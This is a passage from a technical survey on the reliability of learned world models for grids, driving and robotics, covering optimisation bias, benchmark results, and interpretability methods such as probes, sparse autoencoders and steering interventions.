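The example simplifies a real grid in several ways. It treats the frequency as the same everywhere and ignores the inertia that disappears along with the lost plant. It also ignores batteries, the automatic response of other generators, and the drop in some customers' demand as frequency falls. These usually slow the fall after the first moments, so the real times would often be longer than 10 and 4 seconds. A model that also learned from frequency fluctuations before the loss might pick up some sign of low inertia, but only if its training data included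 low-inertia periods. (Wrong models have played a part in historical grid failures too, which the section on power systems covers.)

### Why planning finds the model's optimistic errors

A planner compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. An action can rank first because it is good or because the model's prediction for it is too optimistic. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions with overly optimistic predictions, and this can happen even when the model has no overall bias.

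Suppose a controller uses a model to compare 100 equally good actions, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit. The highest of the 100 predictions will be, on average, 2.5 units too high. The controller chooses that action, and the result is on average 2.5 units worse than predicted, although an engineer who checked all 100 predictions would find an average error near zero.

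The effect can be worse for safety, because the dangerous option is often also the cheap one. For example, 10 of 1,000 possible generator schedules might overload a line. These 10 cost the least because they draw the most power from a cheap plant at the far end of that line. The model misclassifies one of them as safe and classifies the other 999 schedules correctly, an accuracy of 99.9%. The planner rejects the 9 schedules that the model flags as overloads, then chooses the misclassified one because it is the cheapest left.

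A shorter list of options reduces the problem. With 8 actions instead of 100, the average overestimate in the first example falls from 2.5 units to 1.4. Liu and Tian's grid controller has some protection because it ranks a short list of permitted first actions. A planner that chose freely among 8 actions at each of 5 steps would have 32,768 sequences to compare, and far more chances to find one whose predicted value is too high.

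Replanning after each action also helps if the harm is reversible, because the controller will detect that the outcome was worse than predicted. This gives some protection against a slow rise in a transformer's temperature, but little against an action that immediately disconnects a line.

The same selection happens when a policy trains on rollouts. Training reinforces any behaviour that scores well in the model, including behaviour that works only because the model is wrong. Parmar describes how learning can then raise the estimated value of real situations because the model predicts that they lead to situations the real system would never reach. Developers can penalise actions whose predicted outcomes are uncertain, but this works only if the model's uncertainty estimate is high where its predictions are wrong, a problem discussed in a later section.

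### Training and testing in the same model

In the wet-road case from Zhang and colleagues, a vehicle is trained and tested with the same model, which understates skidding. A numerical example shows how large an error such a test can hide.

A vehicle's braking distance is roughly $v^2 / (2\mu g)$, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the coefficient on a real wet road is 0.4, but the world model behaves as if it were 0.7, which is closer to the value for a dry road. A vehicle trained in this model learns to drive as fast as it can while still being able to stop within 40 metres, which the model puts at 23.4 metres per second, or 84 km/h.

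The developer then tests the vehicle in the same model, where it stops within 40 metres every time. On the real road it would need 70 metres. If the obstacle were 40 metres away, the vehicle would hit it at about 55 km/h. A few braking runs on a real wet road would expose the error, but more simulated tests would only make the developer more certain of the wrong result.

Testing with a second model helps only if that model does not share the first one's flaw. Two companies could build separate models from the same public driving footage, and both models could underestimate skidding if the footage contained few skids. Wang and colleagues make the related point that, in systems that combine prediction with action or scoring, shared data and internal representations can cause several parts to fail together.

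Training on generated data can still be useful. Developers trained a planner on videos generated by Drive-WM, a driving world model, and *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this improved the planner in situations outside its original training data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) discusses the same system and warns that the world model's faults can pass to the planners it trains. Because generated scenes can both fill gaps in the data and carry errors, a developer needs real measurements to find out which effect is larger for a given use.

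Zhang and colleagues argue that every system trained in a flawed model, and every certificate that relies on it, inherits the flaw "silently, at scale". Their remedy includes evaluators independent of the vendor (see the section on life-safety rules). The friction example suggests that independent evaluators are not enough, since an outside laboratory that used the vendor's model would also measure 40 metres.

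### Measured failures in video, driving and robot models

Most published measurements of physical error come from models of everyday scenes, driving and robot arms. They show how often learned models break basic physical rules and how hard this is to measure well, but they don't provide a failure rate for a grid model.

#### Realism and physical accuracy

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) built the Physics-IQ benchmark from 66 physical experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles, which gave 396 videos of 8 seconds. A video model received either the first 3 seconds or only the last frame of that segment, and generated the next 5 seconds. The score is based on where, when and how much movement occurs in the real and generated videos, and on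 how closely their pixels match. A score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the real one as a second take of the same experiment is.

The best of the eight model versions the researchers tested had a physics score of 29.5. To measure realism, they showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick the generated one. For Sora, OpenAI's video generator, it picked correctly 55.6% of the time, little better than guessing. But Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0.

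Sora scored low partly because it tends to cut to a new camera angle against instructions, which the benchmark penalises heavily. The researchers found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy. With eight data points, however, only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

One video showed a burning match being lowered into water. In Runway Gen 3's version, a candle appeared from nowhere and caught fire, although every frame looked realistic. Another model, Lumiere, turned a red pool table green as soon as it began generating. Most pool tables are green, so the model had replaced an unusual color with the usual one, much as the grid model assumed the usual inertia.

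Newer results are better, but the benchmark has changed too. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the 198 videos used for testing and found unclear or incorrect text descriptions in 69 of them. In 59, the score counted movement unrelated to the experiment. The paper corrected these faults and revised the scoring. Six newer models then scored between about 25 and 35, and their order changed, with Wan 2.2 falling from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last. Some of the apparent differences in physical accuracy had come from the test itself, which matters to anyone who uses benchmark scores as validation evidence.

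In the audit, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025, 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026 under the original scoring and descriptions. The first two figures come from single runs, and the researchers do not establish what caused the drop. If a vendor can change a hosted model without renaming it, a utility's earlier tests may no longer apply to the model it is using.

The highest physics score among the newest results is 55.0, from *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026). K2V uses Wan 2.2, which scores 32.2 on its own, but moves most of the physical reasoning out of it. A language model plans the main stages of the event, an image editor draws them, and Wan 2.2 fills in the motion between them. FLUX 3, a video model that generates the whole clip itself, scored 51.1. The K2V result shows that a system can greatly improve its score without retraining the video model. People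 can also inspect and correct the planned stages before the system generates the full video.

Although scores have improved, visual quality is still not a reliable guide to physical accuracy. *PVBench* (2026) reports that some models that lead on visual quality rank lower on physical measurements.

#### Faults in driving and robot models

Baraldi and colleagues looked for recurring faults that could make a prediction unsafe, which they call pathologies. They tested six scene generators, five for driving and one for a robot arm. Two AI models scored the scenes from 1 to 4 for visual quality, consistency over time, agreement with the instructions, physical plausibility and, for driving, compliance with traffic rules.

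Every generator's average score was between 2.3 and 2.7. They scored lowest on consistency over time, at 1.8 to 2.2. In one clip, a blue car appeared suddenly from behind a truck, and a planner relying on that clip would have had no warning of it. In another, a car turned abruptly between two frames while traffic lights floated in the air.

The researchers' figures give little support to their suggestion that longer videos should score worse because errors accumulate. MagicDriveDiT, which generates the longest videos at 129 frames, had the best average score, and Panacea came second with 8 frames. The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, however, because the models also receive different amounts of information about the scene. The researchers offer this difference as an explanation for MagicDriveDiT's result. They also acknowledge that human judgement remains more reliable than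 AI scoring.

For robot arms, the study reports that RoboGen broke physical rules in 45.5% of tasks (5 of 11), for example by colliding with a table, compared with 5% for Octo and RT-1-X. People judged the RoboGen tasks by eye, and RoboGen used a different robot in a different simulator, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system is safer.

In larger tests, Octo put the right object in the right place in 16% of 288 familiar tasks and in none of 75 tasks with new instructions. However, Octo and RT-1-X output actions, which makes them policies under the distinction that Wang and colleagues draw. Their failures show that a robot chose or carried out the wrong movement, but not that any model predicted the wrong future.

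### What opacity adds to the damage

A conventional simulator can also be wrong, and a planner can exploit its errors in the same way. The opacity of a learned world model makes such errors harder to notice before an accident, contain across sites, and explain afterwards.

In the inertia example, an engineer with a conventional simulator could compare its value of $H$ with the list of generators running that day before the grid loses a plant. The learned model gives the engineer no such value to check, so the first visible sign of the error is a frequency that falls faster than predicted, and by then only 4 seconds remain. Operators may also be slow to doubt the model. Parmar points to research showing that people's trust in an automated system follows its average performance and adjusts slowly to rare failures. If a model has been right about every disturbance for five years, operators will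 trust it most just before conditions change.

Many sites may use the same model, so they can fail at the same time. Suppose a model wrongly predicts the effect of 1 in 1,000 disturbances. If two control centres use models with unrelated faults, both predictions will be wrong for about 1 in a million of the disturbances that reach both centres. If they use the same model under the same conditions, both will be wrong for 1 in 1,000. Real cases lie between these figures, because sites differ and separate models may share training data.

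Baraldi and colleagues used a separate copy of the driving model MILE to control each of several vehicles in one simulated scene, and they show one vehicle driving into another. They give no collision rate, and different models might also have collided. But sharing a model also lets engineers who find a fault at one site correct it at all the others, provided someone recognises that the model caused the first incident.

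That recognition depends on finding the cause. If the controller kept a complete log, investigators could replay the decision and change one part at a time. For example, they could replace the model's forecasts with the best available estimates of what each action would have done. If the controller then chose a safe action, the forecasts were at fault. If it repeated its original choice, the fault lay in its objective or safety limits. But investigators would need another simulator to estimate the outcomes of the rejected actions, which could also be wrong.

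Even a successful replay may not settle who is responsible. Zhang and colleagues write that using a learned model changes what responsibility depends on but does not remove it. They ask whether the deployer used the system outside the setting where it was tested, whether the operator had enough information to override it, and whether the hardware supplier provided sensors that the model could not handle.

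In the inertia case, the supplier could argue that the utility changed its mix of generators after buying the model. The utility could reply that nobody had told it the model depended on high inertia. If the supplier had known this, it could have stated a minimum $H$ in the contract, and the dispute would be about whether the utility had met that minimum. But the supplier may not have known either, because the assumption existed only as a pattern in the model's parameters.

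## Explaining a model after it has been trained

Engineers have four main ways to look for a hidden assumption in a trained model, such as the grid model's dependence on high inertia. Input attribution estimates which readings a prediction depended on. Probes look for a known quantity in the model's internal state. Sparse autoencoders look there for recurring patterns that nobody has named in advance. With interventions, engineers change something inside the model and measure how its predictions change.

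A neural network calculates its output in a series of layers, and the numbers that each layer passes on are its *activations*. To record or change them, engineers attach a hook, a short piece of code that runs whenever the chosen layer does. Attaching a hook requires a copy of the model, so a customer who can only send inputs to a vendor's server is limited to attribution methods that compare inputs with outputs.

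### Input attribution

Attribution takes one input and one prediction and returns a score for each reading in the input. The simplest version replaces a reading with a reference value, such as its yearly average, and runs the model again. If $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted load on a line given the readings $x$, the score of reading $i$ is:

$$A_i = \hat y(x) - \hat y(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x_i')$$

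Here $x_i'$ is the reference value. Other versions use the derivative of the prediction with respect to each reading. They are much faster for a model with thousands of readings, but a derivative describes only the effect of a very small change.

Scores computed by replacing one reading at a time can mislead when readings carry the same information. Suppose two meters report 80 megawatts on a line and the model's prediction equals the higher of the two. If an engineer replaces either reading alone with a reference value of 50, the prediction stays at 80, so both meters score zero. Replacing both at once would lower the prediction by 30. A replacement can also create a combination of readings that never occurs on a real grid, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model behaves in service.

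One check on an explanation method is to replace the model's trained parameters with random numbers and recalculate the scores. Scores that reflect what the model learned should change completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular methods for image models produced nearly the same heat maps after this replacement. Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture.

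Attribution is also limited to scoring what is in the input, and no check can remove that limit. If nobody supplied the grid model with inertia readings, attribution could not show that they were missing.

### Linear probes

A linear probe takes internal states $z_n$ from many examples, together with the true value $q_n$ of one physical quantity in each. Training finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise the squared error:

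$$\sum_n \left(w^\top z_n + b - q_n\right)^2$$

The probe then estimates the quantity from states outside its training set, and researchers report its accuracy on them. For a yes-or-no property, the probe outputs a probability instead.

A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline, because the probed quantity may have been easy to calculate from the raw inputs. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained probes on VideoMAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, to tell physically possible scenes from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Accuracy peaked at 70.1% in layer 5, but it was already 69.8% in layer 0. That gain of 0.3 percentage points is much smaller than the 3.5-point spread between repetitions, so layers 1 to 5 may not have improved accuracy at all.

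Even an excellent probe shows only that information is present in a model's internal state. Suppose that state holds a power transformer's load $\ell$ and its winding temperature $\tau$, and the model predicts the next load as $0.9\ell + 5$. A probe could read the temperature perfectly, but the prediction does not depend on $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ from 60 to 120 degrees inside the model would leave the prediction unchanged, so the model will miss any consequence of overheating. A probe can also succeed by reading something correlated with the temperature, such as the load over the past few hours. Testing whether the model uses a quantity requires changing that quantity inside the model and checking whether the prediction changes.

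### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It takes a large collection of activation vectors $v$ from one layer and learns to rebuild each of them from a few *features*, chosen from a long list:

$$\alpha = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{dec}\,\alpha + b$$

$$\text{loss} = \|v - \hat v\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\alpha_j|$$

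ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each $\alpha_j$ is zero or positive and measures how strongly feature $j$ is active. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the pattern of activations for one feature. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Developers usually fix the length of each column, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by shrinking every $\alpha_j$ and lengthening the columns to compensate. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active features, which enforces sparsity directly.

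The method returns numbered features without names. A person has to look at when and where each one is active, guess its meaning and test the guess on new data. If the reconstruction error is large, the features leave out part of what the layer contains. If the same features appear in an untrained copy of the model, they reflect patterns in the data or the network's design rather than anything the model learned.

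### Interventions

In an intervention, an engineer replaces an internal state $z$ with $z + \alpha u$, where $u$ is a direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change, and lets the model continue. The engineer then compares the altered prediction with the result expected from physics or a trusted simulator. In a good test, the engineer states in advance what should change and what should stay the same, and includes controls, such as a random change of equal size.

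A test that changes a model's activations must measure something other than the quantity used to make the change. Alam pushed VideoMAE's layer-5 activations along the weight vector of the "impossible" probe. The probe's average probability of "impossible" rose from 0.595 to 1.0, and fell to 0 when Alam pushed the other way. Alam concludes that the model's physical reasoning can be steered. But a probe's score is $w^\top z + b$, and adding $\alpha w/\|w\|$ to $z$ raises it by $\alpha\|w\|$ whatever $w$ is, so a probe trained on random labels would respond in the same way.

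Alam also found that the same push had no effect in layers 6 to 11, and takes this as evidence that the physics is located in layer 5 and earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, which the model finishes calculating before it reaches layer 6, so a push in a later layer cannot change what the probe reads. VideoMAE's encoder also generates no future frames, so the experiment did not test prediction.

### Video models spread motion widely

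In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied larger encoders of two types, V-JEPA 2 (a joint-embedding model) and VideoMAE-v2. They probed every layer with two sets of videos. One contained matched pairs of possible and impossible events. The other showed a simulated ball rolling in a straight line, so the researchers knew its exact speed, acceleration and direction.

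In V-JEPA 2, probes for impossible events performed near chance in the early layers, but their accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. Probes could detect speed almost from the start, but could detect the direction of motion only at that same depth. Accuracy on impossible events declined towards the output, so an engineer who inspected only the last layer would have underestimated what the model had encoded.

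To measure how widely the model spread each quantity, the researchers trained a probe, removed the direction it used from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than chance. The possible-impossible distinction took about 20 rounds. The direction of motion took 40 to 50, and up to 80 near the output. A single probe may still predict the direction of motion well, but the count means that dozens of separate patterns each carry some of the information, so changing one leaves the rest in place.

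When researchers tried to change the direction of motion encoded in V-JEPA 2 through one probe, the result missed the target by more than 80 degrees on average, compared with 90 degrees for angles picked at random. When they adjusted all the probe directions together, the error fell below half a degree. They measured these errors with probes on the encoder, so the experiment shows how to change what the encoder stores but not whether V-JEPA 2 would then predict a different future.

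Alam reports that two or three rounds erased the possible-impossible distinction in the smaller VideoMAE. That probably reflects a weak probe more than a compact representation. The probe was trained on a few hundred videos and started at 70% accuracy, so it had less to lose before it reached chance.

The video encoders apparently represent an object's direction of motion separately from whether its path is possible, whereas a physics simulator would use the same velocity to move the object and to check its path. Only 7% to 13% of the subspace that distinguishes impossible events overlapped with the one for direction of motion, about what random subspaces would give. Both tasks did depend on a shared mechanism, however. Transformers combine information from different places and moments through components called attention heads, and Joseph and colleagues blocked the short-range part of this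 process in the layers where motion direction first appears. The share of variation in direction that a probe could explain fell from 97% to 14%, and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78% to 62%. Accuracy at classifying still photographs barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.1%. This is better evidence than any probe score that the encoders use the blocked calculation, because removing it harmed only the abilities that should need it.

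### Two views of one fluid model

Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from the research group Polymathic AI, predicts how simulated physical systems evolve. It was trained on 19 scenarios, including ordinary fluids, plasmas and exploding stars. Two teams have examined its internal workings and reached different conclusions.

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, began with simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and sometimes roll up into vortices. They averaged the activations of the last layer before the decoder over simulations with vortices, then over simulations without them, and subtracted:

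$$\Delta_{vortex} = \overline{a}_{\,vortices} - \overline{a}_{\,smooth}$$

Subtracting this difference while the model ran made the vortices disappear. That alone is weak evidence, because Walrus predicts how much each part of the picture changes, and the intervention might only have set the changes to zero and left the initial smooth flow in place. The researchers therefore added the difference to a smooth flow, and well-formed vortices appeared. The same method let them control diffusion, which blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids, and speed, which made a vortex form earlier or later.

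The differences also worked in systems that were not used to calculate them. In a simulation of colliding gases, the vortex control increased the number and size of rotating structures, especially along shock fronts, where real vortices tend to form. In a chemical reaction with no moving fluid, it turned drifting spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has an abstract representation of rotation. The chemical result could equally mean that the direction encodes a visual pattern. If so, it would be a poor indicator of vorticity for a safety engineer, because it would respond to spirals of any kind.

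The phrase "single direction" can also mislead here, because the full $\Delta_{vortex}$ has a separate value for every location and time step and so can encode where vortices usually sit. When the researchers averaged over locations and kept only one value per channel, they had to steer much more strongly and got a smaller, less well-formed vortex. Subtracting the full version inverted the pressure field, although removing a vortex should flatten the field. In flows far from forming vortices naturally, steering strongly enough to create one made the pressure and velocity unphysical. The researchers judged results mainly by eye and call the physical realism of steered flows an open problem.

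Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Walrus, also using shear flow. It produced 22,528 features, of which 32 could be active at once. To find those worth examining, they ranked features by how closely their total activity followed *enstrophy*, which measures the total strength of rotation in a fluid:

$$\mathcal{E} = \int |\omega|^2\, dx$$

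Here $\omega$ is the vorticity, or local rate of spin. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time. The researchers shuffled the enstrophy values to calculate a significance threshold of 0.30. But about 10% of all features exceeded this threshold (a figure caption gives 6%), which is well over a thousand candidates for one physical quantity. The threshold was probably too low, because enstrophy changes smoothly as a flow evolves and any two smooth trends are likely to correlate. Shuffling destroys that smoothness, so it underestimates how often a high correlation arises by chance.

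The leading features did not keep a stable meaning. At time step 15, the same features picked out the same channels of fluid in two simulations, but by later steps they no longer did. In a third simulation, even the leading features showed no coherent pattern. The researchers cannot tell whether Walrus lacks stable physical features or whether their autoencoder, restricted to one layer, failed to find them.

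Rosenfeld and Sonnewald got a clearer result from a much simpler check, comparing Walrus's one-step predictions with the simulator's. They could see no difference by eye, but when they measured how much energy the flow held at each scale, Walrus's predictions had systematically too little at medium scales and too much at the smallest ones. Anyone approving the model would learn more from this comparison than from the features. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald connect parts of these errors to particular features in their abstract, but conclude in their analysis that the relationship between the two "remains unclear".

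The two studies are compatible because they examined different layers and used different methods. Fear and colleagues built a direction for a concept they had chosen in advance, while Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used an autoencoder to find structure without labels. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also never altered a feature to see what it did.

### A cyclone feature in a weather model

GraphCast, the learned weather model, represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, each with 512 numbers. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, ran it for one step on every six-hourly weather record from 1979 to 2019. This produced 2.39 billion activation vectors from one layer, or about 5 terabytes at standard precision. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the eighth of 16 layers, with 4,096 features in the version they analysed most closely.

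Researchers looked for a tropical cyclone feature by comparing each feature with maps on which people had marked real cyclones. The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single unit of the original model scored 0.01. F1 combines the share of marked points that a feature detects with the share of its detections that are correct, so a feature with 48% on both would score 0.48. This is a loose match, but it is hard to achieve when cyclones cover only about one point in 10,000. The feature also followed individual storms as they moved, including Hurricane Ida in 2021.

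Other features were less convincing. Two of them rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives nor predicts. The researchers suggest the model infers the ice from the weather, but acknowledge they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice follows the seasons so closely that almost any seasonal feature would track it fairly well. An autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of GraphCast also found daily and seasonal cycles, because these are in the weather data. Some features in the trained model followed the layout of the mesh and had no apparent connection to weather.

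MacMillan and Ouellette then tested the cyclone feature by changing its activity during a ten-day forecast of Ida, started as the storm began to intensify. They multiplied the activity by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at each of the 40 steps, and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct so that its errors would not affect the forecast. Higher factors gave stronger winds and lower central pressure, and lower factors gave the opposite. The storm kept roughly its original path and weakened over land except at a factor of 1.5, where it grew without limit.

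A stronger storm on the map might still be physically impossible, so they checked it against a force balance. Around the eye of a cyclone, the inward pull of the pressure difference approximately balances the outward effects of the storm's rotation and the Earth's:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

Here $g$ is gravitational acceleration, $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ is the distance from the cyclone's eye, $v$ is the wind speed around the eye, and $f$ depends on latitude. The researchers calculated the wind that the altered pressure field should produce and compared it with the wind GraphCast predicted. For moderate changes the two agreed, and the forecasts also came close to conserving mass. This is the most demanding physical check in any of these studies, but it does not show whether the feature itself captures how a cyclone works.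 The researchers acknowledge that later layers may have corrected a crude change.

The code for this analysis is public, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) offers a visual tool for exploring the latent space of such models. Tools like these make it easy to look through thousands of maps. Some of those maps will look meaningful by chance, so physical checks and comparisons with untrained copies of the model become more important.

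### Changing a rollout once

MacMillan and Ouellette adjusted GraphCast at every step, so their experiment does not show that the model can carry an altered quantity forward on its own. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) changed the internal state once and then ran the model for 12 steps without further changes. This is the experiment with two moving objects that produced the four velocity directions.

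The researchers ran the model on 1,024 pairs of histories that were identical until one object's velocity changed, and recorded how each change altered the model's internal state. Four directions summarised these differences well enough. They then used a simple formula to calculate how far to move the internal state along each direction, given the objects' true state and the desired velocity. They fixed every setting and repeated the procedure on three newly trained copies of the model. Two passed every requirement. The third failed in runs without contact, where only 71% of cases met all the criteria.

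Random changes of the same size failed in all three copies, so the effect was specific to the chosen directions. When Liu and Chen tried to change an object's position instead, the altered model met the accuracy target in every case, but so did a model with a random change and a model with no change. Only these controls showed that the experiment had failed. In the velocity experiment, the model's training had included examples of sudden velocity changes, so a model trained only on ordinary records might not respond as well.

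In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) compared reading a state with changing it across several small worlds. They trained the same type of transformer on Othello, three simplified versions of the game, and Rayworld, in which two discs move across a plane and the model sees only a single row of pixels. For each edit, such as moving one disc, they made the same change in the real simulator and compared its next observation with the model's.

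Probes read the state well in every model, but edits made through them became less effective in Othello with each simplification of the rules, and failed in Rayworld for the discs' continuous positions. The researchers then trained a second network to map the simulator's state to the model's internal state, and used its output to overwrite one layer. In Rayworld, this method successfully edited the continuous positions. Neither a successful probe nor a failed edit is therefore enough to establish whether a model responds to a quantity.

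### Which models expose compact variables

The table lists the smallest internal change that gave researchers control of a physical quantity in each model.

| Model | Training data | Change that worked | How researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video encoders (Joseph and colleagues) | Video | Dozens of directions at once | Probes on the encoder |
| Walrus (Fear and colleagues) | Simulated physical fields | One direction, most effective with a value for every location | Mostly by eye |
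| GraphCast (MacMillan and Ouellette) | Weather records | One feature, at every step | Wind, pressure, force balance |
| Two-object model (Liu and Chen) | Positions and velocities | Four directions, once | Simulator, with controls |
| Rayworld model (Brodjian and colleagues) | Rows of pixels | A whole layer, for continuous positions | Simulator's next observation |

Models that received physical quantities as numbers had compact controls, while models that had to infer the physics from images mostly did not. Joseph and colleagues draw a similar contrast between their video encoders and Walrus, and suggest that the outcome depends on a model's training data and objective. This is plausible, because a model that receives pressure and wind speed directly has less need to spread them across many patterns.

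The comparison is loose, however, because each team chose its own quantity, method and standard of success, and Walrus seemed orderly or unclear depending on which team examined it. Compact control of a quantity also does not mean that the quantity stays where it was found, as Chen and Liu showed for velocity. Grid models take in numerical measurements, as GraphCast does, which is a mild reason for optimism, but none of these studies examined one.

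### What an explanation can contribute to approval

An explanation is most useful to someone approving a model when it leads to a test with a measurable result. Suppose an engineer suspects that a grid model ignores inertia. They could use a conventional simulator to generate records in which the inertia constant $H$ varies, run the model on them, and train probes to estimate $H$ from its internal state. If linear and nonlinear probes both fail, the model probably does not represent inertia, and the utility should not use it on low-inertia days without further evidence.

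If a probe succeeds, the engineer can halve $H$ inside the model. The predicted frequency should then begin to fall twice as fast after the loss of a plant, and predictions that do not depend on inertia should stay the same. If a utility has measurements from low-inertia days, comparing them with the model's forecasts would be quicker and more reliable. The internal test is useful when such days have been rare. It also requires someone to suspect that inertia matters. A sparse autoencoder might reveal an unsuspected dependence, but in Walrus it mostly revealed features that nobody could name.

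After an incident, investigators with a complete log could replay the forecast, then replace one part of the latent state that produced the wrong prediction with the corresponding part from a similar day when the model was right. If replacing the part associated with line temperature corrects the forecast, temperature is a plausible cause. They would also need to try random replacements of the same size, because a large enough change might correct the forecast by accident. If the model spreads temperature over dozens of directions, as the video encoders do with motion, the replacement would be large and the diagnosis less certain.

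Explanations can also suggest which tests to run. If attribution shows that a forecast relies heavily on one meter, engineers can test what happens when that meter fails. Some of GraphCast's features follow its mesh, so forecasters could check against past weather whether its forecast errors do too. MacMillan and Ouellette propose amplifying the cyclone feature to generate unlikely storms with little computation. Those storms could help planners think of scenarios, but they come from the model under examination and may share its errors, as would a braking test run in the model that trained the vehicle.

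### The dispute over mandatory explanation

The argument for requiring explanations is that examining a model might reveal a fault that testing missed, before the grid meets the conditions that expose it. The requirement would also make suppliers look for hidden assumptions they would otherwise have no reason to investigate, and would give investigators information to use after a failure. Fear and colleagues are optimistic that the methods can support such a requirement. They write that their results increase confidence that such models learn real physical principles, and that engineers could audit a model by testing how it responds to targeted interventions.

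Rosenfeld and Sonnewald examined the same model and advise caution about claims regarding what it has learned, unless interpretability methods improve fundamentally or developers design models to be interpretable from the start. They warn that analyzing more than 20,000 features is prone to error and confirmation bias. An approval process would make this worse, because a supplier would have an incentive to search thousands of features and submit the few that resemble textbook physics.

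The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects more broadly in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, and the user cannot know where. She argues that developers should build models that people can understand directly (the subject of the next section). Her objection applies most strongly to explanations that replace the model with a simpler account of its behaviour. It applies less to interventions, which run the model itself and produce results that others can repeat.

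Experiments on people offer little support for making explanations mandatory. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how the model calculated its answer were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than those who saw only the answer, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them.

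Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model gave clinicians a chance to notice that it was relying on the wrong ones. When the same predictions came with these heat maps, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant.

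Neither experiment involved a control room or a world model, and operators who train with one system for years might learn to use its explanations better. But both tested whether people who see the reasons for a prediction will recognise a bad one, which is the assumption behind showing explanations to operators. Even if explanations did help, an operator with four seconds before customers lose power would not have time to study one.

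The case for explanation is stronger for engineers, who have weeks to study a model and can run controls. A regulator could reasonably require suppliers to give access to the model's internal states, keep logs that allow replay, and support any claim about what the model represents with interventions and controls that an independent party can repeat. If the rule only required suppliers to "explain" the model, they could comply with a heat map that would look the same if the model had learned nothing. With present methods, neither heat maps nor repeatable interventions justify fewer tests against the physical system.

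## Models built to be interpretable

Developers can also assign meanings to some of a model's internal numbers before training, so nobody has to search for those quantities afterwards. For the grid model that ignored inertia, this would mean making the inertia constant $H$ an explicit setting.

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, distinguish physical interpretability from the more common aim of making models physically informed. A *physically informed* model uses knowledge of physics to learn faster or predict better. In a *physically interpretable* model, the internal state also has an explicit physical meaning. A model can respect a law of physics even if its internal variables don't correspond to quantities an engineer can identify.

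### Latent variables with names and units

The most direct method reserves part of the latent state for named quantities. Developers split $z$ into a physical part $z_p$ and a remainder $z_v$, and train the encoder on two terms:

$$\text{loss} = \|o - \hat o\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z_p - q\|^2$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $\hat o$ is the model's reconstruction of it, $q$ holds measured values of the physical quantities, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Without the second term, one model could store a train's position and velocity while another stored a mixture of the two, since both would reconstruct the observation equally well. The second term discourages the mixture because it is large when the stored values don't match the measured ones.

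Exact values of $q$ are rare outside a simulator, so Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) trained their model, PIWM, on rough ranges for $q$ like those a GPS receiver provides (*Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*). PIWM predicts motion with an equation whose form the researchers chose in advance, and training adjusts only the equation's parameters, such as a mass or a length.

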